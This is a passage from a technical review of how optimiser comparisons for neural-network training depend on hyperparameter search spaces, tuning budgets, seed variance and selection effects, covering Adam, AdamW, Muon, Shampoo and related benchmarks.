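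The algebra does not rank optimisers when neither can reproduce the other. Choi and colleagues found no consistent order among Adam, NAdam and RMSProp, though RMSProp usually did slightly worse. They also kept the batch size fixed on each workload, and they expect their detailed findings to hold only for similar workloads and protocols.

### Rankings that depend on the search space

Two published comparisons had found cases where Adam did worse than simpler methods. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam had worse held-out accuracy than SGD on every workload they tried. In *DeepOBS* (2019), a suite of test problems for optimisers, no optimiser won overall, and Adam did worse than momentum on one of the image classifiers. Choi and colleagues reproduced part of each study and then enlarged the hyperparameter search space.

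The case from Wilson and colleagues was the image classifier VGG on CIFAR-10. A search over the initial learning rate alone gave Adam and RMSProp a worse test error than SGD and momentum, as the 2017 paper had reported. When Choi and colleagues also searched over momentum and eps, all four methods reached nearly the same error. The errors were again nearly equal when they used their own code and tuned the learning-rate schedule, leaving the optimisers' other settings alone.

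In the first of these experiments, the final search space for Adam covered eps values from 10^6 to 10^10. At such values, Adam is practically equivalent to momentum, so the result is not evidence that rescaling each weight helps on this task. If anything, it suggests the opposite. It does refute the original conclusion that choosing Adam reduces accuracy, which held only for Adam with eps near zero and a schedule designed in advance.

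Tuning more settings changed the ranking of the optimisers on two DeepOBS workloads, an image classifier for CIFAR-100 and a small network trained on *War and Peace*. With only a constant learning rate tuned, Adam did worse than momentum on the classifier, and SGD was slightly ahead of both on the text. With all settings tuned, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both workloads, as expected from the inclusion argument. Choi and colleagues conclude that the search space "may be the single most important factor explaining the rankings" in recent comparisons.

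Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, named the problem hyperparameter deception. A procedure for comparing two optimisers is deceptive if it could lead even an honest researcher to conclude that the first is better and, with a different search space or seed, that it isn't. Cooper and colleagues model the worst that careless or arbitrary choices could do by imagining a demon that can run any search and show the researcher only some of the logs.

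They used VGG on CIFAR-10 as their example too, and the two search spaces again gave opposite answers, each of which the error bars seemed to support. The error bars describe how results vary when the same search is repeated, not how they would change under another search space. A significance test can therefore make a researcher more confident in a conclusion that the choice of ranges produced. There is no obvious way to extend the test to account for that choice, because nobody draws search spaces at random from a known distribution.

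Their proposed defence is a logic for deciding when a conclusion deserves belief, and they prove that a modified form of random search never leads to contradictory conclusions within a given amount of computing time. The proof doesn't show that a conclusion is true, and a demon with more computing time might still overturn it. Cooper's later thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), therefore advises researchers to decide how sceptical to be for each task and to state how they chose their ranges and grids.

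Some comparisons remain unsettled even with a larger search space. Choi and colleagues chose a search space for each optimiser on each workload after one or sometimes two rounds of preliminary runs. They checked that the best values lay away from the edges, and also published the initial ranges. But they concede that the effort behind these choices is hard to quantify, because the first guesses already drew on experience with these models. Using identical ranges for every optimiser would be no fairer, because hyperparameters with the same name can need quite different values, or even have different units, under different update rules.

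### Counting the cost of the search

The inclusion argument describes what happens when people can tune extensively, but Prabhu Teja S and colleagues object that many people can do only a little tuning. They define an optimiser as an update rule plus a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, which makes the search space part of the optimiser. They say its inventor should supply that distribution and that the same one must be used for every task. An optimiser that gives excellent results only in a narrow range of settings may then be a worse choice than one that gives good results with almost any settings.

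Their test used nine tasks, mostly from DeepOBS. Because inventors of optimisers seldom supply hyperparameter distributions, the researchers derived their own. They ran a wide random search on each task, kept all configurations within 20 per cent of the best result, and fitted a distribution to these. They then measured how good the best of k random trials was for each optimiser and each k.

Prabhu Teja S and colleagues found that Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task, at every tuning budget they tried. On the classification tasks, tuning fewer settings was better on average up to about 16 trials. With more trials, the version of Adam with all four settings free caught up to within 2 or 3 per cent. The SGD variants started about 20 per cent behind and were still about 10 per cent behind at the end, although they did best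 on a few tasks. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues conclude that tuning only the learning rate is the safer choice for Adam, while Choi and colleagues advise tuning everything if one can do tens of runs.

Much of this disagreement comes from the protocols. In the nine-task study, eps never exceeded 1, and the search drew it independently of the learning rate. Adam could therefore hardly ever behave like momentum, and many trials must have combined a large eps with a learning rate too small for it. Choi and colleagues had avoided both problems, but they used ranges fitted to each workload, which someone facing a new task doesn't have. The nine-task study also took its distributions from earlier searches on the same tasks it used for the test, and its budgets don't include those searches.

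Prabhu Teja S and colleagues relied on a calculation by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, which turns a single random search into a curve of expected results at every smaller budget. Suppose an experimenter has run N random trials and recorded the score of each, with higher scores better. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and F_below(v) the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are, which has probability F(v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n fall below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v, so

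```
expected best of n = sum over all observed scores v of
                     v * [ F(v)^n - F_below(v)^n ]
```

Suppose five trials of optimiser A gave accuracies of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70 per cent, and five of optimiser B gave 65, 65, 66, 66 and 67 per cent.

| Trials allowed | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

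Reporting only the best trial, 70 against 67, would make A the clear winner. Someone who can afford one trial should choose B, and with two trials there is nothing between them. (A's expected best of five is 68.5 and not 70, because the formula treats the observed scores as a population to draw from afresh, and five new draws would miss the 70 about a third of the time.)

Dodge and colleagues found such crossings in real comparisons. To classify the sentiment of sentences, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a small neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network was better beyond that. In another comparison, the best way of using pretrained word representations changed twice as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days. They also checked fifty papers chosen at random from a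 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported all the details of the search that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

The curve takes little compute to produce because it reuses runs that the experimenter has already made. However, its formula assumes independent random trials, so it doesn't apply to manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation. The curve also leaves out the effort spent choosing the search space. If a researcher spent a month finding good ranges for a favoured optimiser, the expected best result of one trial will look impressive because of that earlier work.

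### Two rules for a fair contest

Benchmark designers have to fix a tuning protocol in advance, and AlgoPerf offers two, which amount to rival definitions of fair tuning. Under the external-tuning ruleset, entrants submit a single search space or list of configurations for all workloads. The benchmark samples several configurations, trains each, and counts the best one on each workload. This is close to the definition of an optimiser as a rule plus a distribution. Under the self-tuning ruleset, entrants submit one configuration for all workloads. Training may take one and a half times as long as under external tuning, but any tuning has to happen within the run and counts towards that time. Under both rulesets, entrants may set only the batch size separately for each workload.

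The external ruleset suits a practitioner who can do a handful of runs per task, and the self-tuning ruleset suits one who can't, such as a team about to start a single very expensive run. Different optimisers won the two tracks in the first competition. Neither ruleset counts the tuning that entrants do beforehand, and the workloads are public. In the 2026 self-tuning round, two entries used Muon with different settings and different code, and Kasimbeg and colleagues tested the differences between them one at a time. Giving the better-engineered code the other entry's settings lowered its score from 0.42 to 0.31, where 1 is the maximum. Keeping the better settings but using the plain version of the code lowered it only to 0.38. So the entrants' private tuning accounted for most of the difference between the two Muon entries.

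To measure how much tuning helps, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran sweeps of 100 configurations for each of four optimisers, training every configuration on all nine workloads. The optimisers were NAdamW, Muon, AdEMAMix (AdamW with a second, much slower average of past gradients) and single-worker DiLoCo, which alternates between stretches of AdamW steps and one larger step. Each run's score was the workload's time limit divided by the time the run took to reach the target, so a run that reached it exactly at the limit scored 1. A run that missed the target could still score above 0 if a curve fitted to its results reached the target within twice the limit, and scored 0 otherwise.

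They then compared two ways of choosing configurations. The per-task ceiling is the average score when the best of the 100 configurations is chosen separately for each of the nine workloads. The shared score is the best average that any single configuration achieves over all nine. Dividing the shared score by the ceiling gives the fraction of its tuned performance that an optimiser keeps without tuning for each workload.

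| Optimiser | Per-task ceiling | Best shared configuration | Share kept | Configurations averaging 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

In the same runs, Muon is 31 per cent ahead of NAdamW when each workload gets its own settings and 6 per cent behind when all workloads share one configuration. Whether Muon is the better optimiser here therefore depends on whether "tuned" means tuned for each workload or tuned once for all of them.

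The figures are rough because each ceiling is an average of nine maxima over 100 runs, which lucky runs inflate, and because the best shared configuration was chosen on the same workloads used to score it, which favours it. The last column has a more serious weakness, because the four search spaces differ greatly in width. DiLoCo's learning rate ranged from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three, while NAdamW's range spanned a factor of 500 and AdEMAMix's a factor of 10,000. Muon had nine settings to tune, including a multiplier for the learning rate of its matrix part that spanned six orders of magnitude. DiLoCo's failure rate was only 1 per cent probably because somebody had already narrowed its ranges to good values, so it is weak evidence that DiLoCo is easy to tune.

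The same caution applies to their curves of expected score against budget, which extend the idea of Dodge and colleagues to nine workloads at once. DiLoCo leads for budgets of up to five configurations, after which NAdamW and Muon overtake it. DiLoCo's early lead might well disappear if its search space were as wide as the others.

A shared configuration does so much worse because a good learning rate for one workload is often bad for another. Kasimbeg and colleagues compared the best tenth of the configurations with the whole sample and found that the learning rate was always one of the two settings that mattered most. Most of the algorithms were also sensitive to momentum. For NAdamW, the learning rates of the top 5 per cent of configurations hardly overlapped between two speech recognition workloads that use the same recordings and differ only in the network. For AdEMAMix, the good range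 for reconstructing MRI scans barely overlapped with those of three other workloads and did not overlap at all with those of two more. The top 5 per cent is only five configurations, so the exact edges of these ranges mean little. But no single learning rate can lie inside two ranges that don't overlap, so a shared configuration has to lose some performance on at least one workload.

### Shampoo against Muon

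In June 2026, a public dispute over Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimiser, called into question what it means for an optimiser to be tuned. On the optimiser track of the nanoGPT speedrun, Shampoo first took 4,100 steps to reach the target loss, far more than Muon. After retuning, and with an undocumented numerical flag, it took 3,325 steps and matched Muon. Further tuning then reduced Muon's count to 3,250.

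Some algebra gives a reason to have doubted the first figure. Shampoo keeps running averages L of G G^T and R of G^T G, where G is the gradient matrix of a layer, and its update is

```
L^(-1/4) G R^(-1/4)
```

If the averaging is switched off, L and R contain only the current gradient G. If G = U S V^T is its singular value decomposition, then L^(-1/4) is U S^(-1/2) U^T and R^(-1/4) is V S^(-1/2) V^T. Shampoo's update, L^(-1/4) G R^(-1/4), is then U V^T, which is what Muon computes from G when its momentum is zero. Muon is not fully a special case of Shampoo, because Muon transforms the momentum matrix while Shampoo usually builds L and R from the gradients. Still, the two methods are close enough that a gap of hundreds of steps should have raised the question of whether the search had covered Shampoo's good settings. Choi and colleagues recommend suspecting the search when an optimiser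 does worse than one of its special cases.

The usual descriptions of a search space leave out numerical options like this flag. Such an option can change the result as much as a listed hyperparameter, because computing inverse fourth roots turns very small eigenvalues into very large ones and magnifies rounding errors. By the definition of Choi and colleagues, Shampoo with the flag and Shampoo without it are different optimisers. Somebody who tuned every documented setting would still have tested only Shampoo without the flag.

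Tuning effort is also uneven across optimisers on this benchmark. Prime Intellect describes Muon as the track's reference optimiser and the starting point of most entries, so entrants have probably done most of their trial and error on settings that suit it. Any other optimiser substituted into a Muon recipe starts with an initialisation and a schedule chosen for Muon.

In the 2024 post that introduced Muon, Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, proposed open contests as a remedy for badly tuned baselines, since anyone who believes a baseline is poorly tuned can tune it and take the record. This worked in June, when retuning Shampoo corrected a misleading figure and a retuning of Muon followed. But a figure is corrected only if someone cares enough to do the work, and the contest doesn't establish how many trials each side had. The result therefore depends on who tuned last as well as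 on the optimisers.

Muon's final lead after the dispute was 75 steps, or about 2 per cent. Such a margin shows little, because a change to Muon's settings alone moved its result by more. In a *Leaderboard* that lists the track's baselines from April 2026, Muon needed 3,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01, and 3,500 with both settings a quarter higher.

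## How chance and selection inflate reported gains

Muon's final lead of 75 steps over Shampoo could come from a better update rule, better tuning or luck. Every run's result depends partly on luck because of its random seed, and a search adds to this because the run with the lowest loss among many tends to be a lucky one. Extra trials can improve a reported result both by finding better settings and by making a lucky run more likely, but only the gain from better settings lasts when somebody repeats the run with another seed.

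### The best of many equal configurations

Suppose that k configurations are equally good, and that the seed adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each final loss. The best of the k results will still look better than the average, by an expected

```
lead = s * integral over x of [ x * k * phi(x) * Phi(x)^(k-1) ]
```

where phi and Phi are again the normal density and its cumulative distribution. A given run comes out x standard deviations better than average with density phi(x), the other k - 1 runs all do worse with probability Phi(x)^(k-1), and any of the k runs may be the best one.

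To convert this into a loss, we need a measured value of s. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 50 million weights on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds, using the best settings they had found. The final validation losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027.

| Equal configurations tried | Expected lead of the best | Lead if s = 0.0027 |
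|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 s | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 0.0068 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s | 0.0088 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 s | 0.0104 |

The formula of Wen and colleagues implies that 10 per cent more data lowers the loss of a model with 1.2 billion weights by about 0.009. If the loss varied as much between seeds at that size, the best of 100 identical configurations would seem to save 7 or 8 per cent of the data. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation s comes from only five runs, and its 95 per cent interval is about 0.0016 to 0.0078.

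When one optimiser gets more trials than another, this luck can produce a false ranking. If a new optimiser gets 100 trials and an equally good baseline gets 10, the new one will lead by about one s on average. If the baseline gets a single run at published settings, the expected lead is 2.51 s. Noisy settings also have an advantage. Ajroldi and colleagues found that losses varied up to three times as much between seeds at high learning rates or small batch sizes, so a search that keeps the lowest single loss will pick such settings more often than their average loss justifies.

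Real searches mix luck with real differences. Let the true losses of the configurations vary with standard deviation t. The best observed result then leads the average by the factor in the table times sqrt(t^2 + s^2), and the real part of that lead is, on average, the fraction

```
t^2 / (t^2 + s^2)
```

In a first, wide sweep, the spread of the candidates' true scores (t) may be ten times the spread from noise (s), and 99 per cent of the best candidate's lead is real. Late in tuning, when all the candidates are close to the optimum, t might be 0.001 and s 0.0027. The best of 100 then leads by 0.0072, but only 0.0009 of that lead would remain if the run were repeated. The expected-best curves of Dodge and colleagues include both real gains and luck, so a curve that is still rising at large budgets may be rising because of luck.

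Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners*, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, describes it for any quantity selected because it scored best, such as the most successful policy in a randomised trial. The usual estimate of the winner's effect is biased and the usual confidence interval is unreliable. The paper derives estimates and intervals that correct for the selection, but such corrections also need the losing candidates' results, which papers on optimisers often leave out.

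### Two groups of identical runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that random seeds alone can produce a statistically significant difference between two groups of runs. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding its actions, in this case the movements of a simulated running animal. The researchers ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

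The experiment shows that an average over five seeds can mislead, but not how often it does, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways and only one split had to be striking. Reinforcement learning is also much noisier than language-model pretraining. For one of the paper's TRPO set-ups, the reported standard error implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 28 per cent of the average score.

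Common practices in deep reinforcement learning inflated reported gains further. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only the best-performing runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

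### Where the variation comes from

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of variation on five tasks: classifying images, segmenting images, two language tasks with the model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, they trained 200 times, changing that source and holding the others fixed. They also ran each of three hyperparameter search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

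The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance in results. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data or, on average, repeating the hyperparameter search. Researchers who vary only the starting weights therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

Bouthillier and colleagues then compared this noise with published progress on their benchmarks. The average improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single result. Their significance test at the 5 per cent level requires a gap of 2.33 standard deviations when each method has one run, so a typical published gain would fail it. This gain would also be smaller than the 2.51 standard deviations that selection alone produces among 100 equally good configurations.

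They simulated what happens when researchers declare a winner by this typical margin. With one run per method, the rule produced a false improvement about 10 per cent of the time and missed about 75 per cent of the real ones. Averaging 50 runs but keeping the same margin cut false alarms to below 5 per cent and raised the misses to about 90 per cent. Misses rose because they counted a method as meaningfully better if it won at least 75 per cent of individual comparisons, which takes a gap of only 0.95 standard deviations. That gap is smaller than the margin, so the difference between two precise averages will nearly always fall below the margin too. A rule based on the share of comparisons won, with a confidence interval around it, had about 5 per cent false alarms and 30 per cent misses.

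### What the remedies cost

The direct cure for selection luck is to rerun the chosen configuration with fresh seeds and to report only the new runs. The baseline needs the same treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given gap at the 5 per cent level, each method needs roughly

```
n = 15.7 * (s / gap)^2   runs
```

With s at 0.0027, detecting a gap of 0.003, perhaps equivalent to 3 per cent more data, takes 13 runs per method, and detecting a gap of 0.001 takes 115. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten seeds as a practical minimum and warns against counting observations within a run as if they were independent runs. For example, an error bar calculated from the individual sequences in Ajroldi and colleagues' 838-million-token validation set is only 0.0006. It leaves out the variation between seeds, which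 is more than four times as large.

Fresh seeds show how good one configuration is. A claim about an optimiser also depends on which configuration the search happened to find. Let V be the variance of one result and r the correlation between results that share one search. The variance of an average over n runs is then

```
V/n + r * V * (n - 1)/n
```

which never falls below r * V. With r at 0.1, 100 runs are worth about nine independent ones. Removing this floor means repeating the whole search for every run, which took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours for 100 results, compared with 21 hours for a single search followed by reruns. They recommend the cheaper procedure, provided that it varies everything else, including the data split. On their tasks this was worth between 2 and 100 independent searches, while varying only the starting weights was worth 2 at best.

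Pairing means giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair, which requires no extra runs. The variance of that difference is 2 * s^2 * (1 - r), where r is now the correlation between the paired runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average benchmark score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds. Training first on an artificial language added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points to those scores, so the gain varied less than the baseline did. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from -0.3 to +0.9, so an experiment with one seed could have shown either a gain or a loss.

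Pairing runs by seed helps only if a shared seed makes both runs go well or badly together, and training is often too unstable for that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for a model with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing either one reduced the variation only slightly, which suggests that almost any disturbance is enough to cause most of it. Changing the optimiser is a large disturbance, so shared seeds may help little when comparing optimisers.

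Another remedy that takes little compute is to choose settings using all the runs in a sweep together. Ajroldi and colleagues repeated a sweep with four seeds, and the best batch size was 32 for two of them and 64 for the other two. When they fitted a smooth bowl-shaped surface to each sweep and took its lowest point, the standard deviation of the chosen batch size fell from 18.5 to 6.6. The fit assumes that the loss has that shape near the optimum.

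Competitions use significance rules. The nanoGPT speedrun's documentation, *Modded-NanoGPT*, requires enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that a recipe's mean loss is at most 3.28. The agents' *Leaderboard* for the optimiser track accepts a single run below 3.275. If that margin is meant as a 1 per cent test, it assumes an s of about 0.0021, close to the value measured by Ajroldi and colleagues. (As printed, its formula for several runs would accept a mean of 3.30, so it probably contains an error.)

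The speedrun waives the test for changes that only make the code faster. This let in records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, with a mean loss of 3.281, which misses the target. Keller Jordan suspected that the cause was a small change to numerical constants, made while retiming an earlier record, and let the records stand. Parameter Golf, a similar contest, requires both p < 0.01 and an improvement of at least 0.005 over the current best, according to its rules page, *record submissions*. This minimum gap blocks many tiny gains that are due to luck, but it also rejects real improvements smaller than 0.005.

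A significance test at the 1 per cent level accounts for luck in a single submission, but not for the attempts before it. If an entrant tries 100 recipes whose true mean is exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. Passing also shows only that a recipe reaches the target, not that it is better than the previous record.

### Can large runs do without repeats?

Researchers who train large models often reply that repeating a run would cost too much, and that large models vary less between seeds anyway. Whether repeats cost too much depends partly on the budget. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) mention a suite of ten models with 7 billion weights each that differ only in their seeds. But nobody repeats the most expensive runs ten times. Selection doesn't inflate the result of a single large run at settings fixed in advance, but the difference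 between that run and one baseline run still has a standard deviation of 1.41 s, where s is the standard deviation between seeds.

The evidence that larger models vary less is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when models were trained with different seeds, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) found that its largest model varied less between pretraining seeds than its base-size one, but the order among the other sizes depended on the task. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Most runs behaved consistently, and the only two outliers were at the largest size, where the loss spiked during training.

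Chance also affects loss and benchmark accuracy differently. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three separately drawn sets of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of the loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032 depending on the batch size, and a batch of 64 was best every time. Picking the best of 100 equally good configurations would appear to lower the loss by a negligible 0.0005 at the smallest standard deviation and by 0.008 at the largest. Three runs are too few to tell which standard deviation is typical. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting weights changed.

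Repeating only the last part of a training run takes less compute than repeating all of it, and still gives some measure of chance variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90 per cent of its training and ran the last tenth three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, though scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. This gives a lower bound on the variation between full runs, because the three runs shared the first nine tenths of training and any chance effects in it.

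### Thousands of runs against one validation set

Fresh seeds don't remove luck that comes from the validation set. The speedrun always measures loss on the same 10,485,760 tokens, so a recipe that happens to suit them will do so with every seed. Each time an entrant keeps a change because it lowered that loss, the recipe may adapt a little further to those tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues' sampling error of 0.0006 came from a set 80 times larger. Scaled to the speedrun's set, it would be about 0.0056 for a similar model. Most of that error cancels when two models are scored on the same tokens, since a hard passage is hard for both. A long search can exploit the rest, and by the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 trials could gain about 3.85 standard deviations of that remaining error.

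*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues, 2019) examined over a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly check their progress on one held-out set and a separate set decides the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This result may not extend to agents that make thousands of runs, like those of Prime Intellect, because they reuse a validation set more than most human entrants do.

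Jordan's documentation responds to the concern about overfitting with a scaled-up test. A version of the recipe enlarged to 1.5 billion weights matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, for $233 instead of $576. This shows that the early recipe's gains were at least partly general, but the test dates from October 2024, so it doesn't cover the dozens of records since. A direct check would score successive record recipes on text from the same source that no entrant has used. It would only require retraining each recipe once and running it once over the new text, but the organisers would have to keep that text out of later tuning, because it would become another validation set once entrants selected on it.

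## Whether newer optimisers beat a well-tuned AdamW

A claim that one optimiser is better than another is incomplete without the workload, network size, run length and tuning protocol. Changing any one of these has reversed published rankings. Researchers have confidently reached opposite conclusions about whether newer optimisers beat a well-tuned AdamW, often because their experiments differed in one of these ways.

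### SGD, Adam and the early benchmarks

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues argued against Adam with both theory and experiments. They constructed a classification problem on which SGD makes no errors on new examples while Adam gets almost half wrong. On real networks, Adam could reach a lower training loss than SGD and still do worse on held-out data, though Choi and colleagues later closed the gap on held-out data for one network by tuning more settings.

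The advice also depended on the kind of network. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 optimisers on image classifiers and a language model, and the language model's training collapsed with plain SGD. They attribute this to the very uneven curvature of its loss, which a single learning rate handles badly. For language models, the open question is therefore whether any other optimiser improves on AdamW.

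In 2021, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig made the first large attempt to rank the alternatives, using over 50,000 training runs of fifteen optimisers. They found no clear winner, because the best method varied across workloads. Trying several optimisers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one, so either is a reasonable way to use a fixed number of trials. Their workloads were small by current standards and included no large language model.

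In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues moved closer to current practice by testing optimisers on BERT- and T5-type models. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned, and the ranking of the optimisers could reverse as the learning rate decayed.

### Eleven optimisers, tuned one setting at a time

Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained many of the reported gains. They list ten recent optimisers whose inventors claimed they were faster than AdamW, eight of them by a factor of 2. Several of the papers had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues retuned only that learning rate, on a model with about 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new method that is twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better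 learning rate.

Their own study compares AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. Training data ranged from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla value of about 20 tokens per weight, which DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Four of the alternatives were matrix-based (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion). The others included NAdamW, the sign-based method Lion, and MARS, which uses the difference between successive gradients to reduce noise.

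For each optimiser, they started near its inventors' recommended settings and listed candidate values for every hyperparameter. They tried all the values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and adopted a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They then did the same for the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until a full pass changed nothing. With eight hyperparameters and five values each, a pass takes about 40 runs, while a full grid search would take 390,625. In their published example, a longer warm-up lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and also halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

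This method, called coordinate descent, stops when changing any one setting no longer improves the configuration, though changing two together might. The threshold of 0.003 is also close to the noise. If losses varied between seeds by 0.0027, as in the small model of Ajroldi and colleagues, an equally good value would pass the threshold by luck about one time in five. All eleven optimisers went through the same procedure, so these weaknesses probably add more noise than bias to the comparison.

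Full sweeps at every size would have taken too much computing time, so after the first six combinations of size and data, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. At 1.2 billion weights, they took the settings from a curve fitted to the smaller models. A full sweep for AdamW at that size, on the shortest run length, showed that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. By the conversion given earlier, a gap of 0.003 is equivalent to about 3 per cent of the data, which matters when the speedup is only 1.1.

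| Weights | Data (multiple of Chinchilla) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 520 million | 1 to 4 | Muon fastest; matrix-based methods about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW |
| 130 to 520 million | 8 | SOAP and Kron take the lead from Muon |
| 130 and 300 million | 16 | SOAP ahead of Muon; at 130 million, NAdamW also ahead of Muon |
| 1.2 billion | 1 to 8 | NAdamW, Muon and SOAP all about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW |

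The highest speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was 1.4, and the methods that scale each weight separately averaged less than 1.2. The lead of the matrix-based methods grew with the amount of data and shrank as the model grew. SOAP and Kron may gain on long runs because, unlike Muon, they keep statistics on the squared gradient.

The result at 1.2 billion weights is awkward for Muon because of how little NAdamW changes. Where AdamW uses the momentum m in its update, NAdamW uses

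```
beta1 * m + (1 - beta1) * g
```

which gives the current gradient g extra weight and needs no matrix computation. At this size, Muon and SOAP were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW. The lower losses also failed to improve the model's abilities. After 193 billion tokens, the average score on ten language benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW.

Ordinary tuning errors were enough to change the methods' ranking. On the model with 520 million weights, doubling SOAP's best learning rate reduced its advantage over MARS. Changing weight decay alone could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too high, so a comparison partway through training would have favoured the worse setting.

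Sophia's case shows that a careful search can still give a misleading baseline. Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight, and its inventors had tuned AdamW's peak learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with shuffled data. With shuffled data, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million weights. SOAP's inventors had also tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to the new benchmark's result.

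### A benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each method carefully but reached a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 processor hours. AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly the best on their largest model, which had 720 million weights, and AdEMAMix also led on most of the smaller runs. A version of Muon with weight decay was best only in the shortest run of one series, which used 1 billion tokens and small batches, and it fell behind AdEMAMix in longer runs.

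Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. The most heavily tuned experiments in the rival study used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and MARS reduce the noise of small batches by averaging or correcting gradients. By this explanation, the two methods' advantage should fade as larger batches reduce the noise, leaving the matrix-based methods ahead.

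The results of Semenov and colleagues do not fit that account well. MARS did poorly with their smallest batches but improved as the batch grew, reaching second place at 262,000 tokens. For the 720-million-weight model, they used a batch of 1 million tokens, well inside the range that should favour Muon, and MARS was still ahead of Muon.

For that larger model, the explanation has to be tuning instead. Wen and colleagues usually found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008 at a comparable size, while the other group used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for Muon's matrices and for the embeddings, which improved Muon's results. The other group tuned near the Chinchilla amount of data and kept those settings for longer runs, except that it retuned its smallest model for 16.8 billion tokens. After that retuning,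 SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix but did not overtake it.

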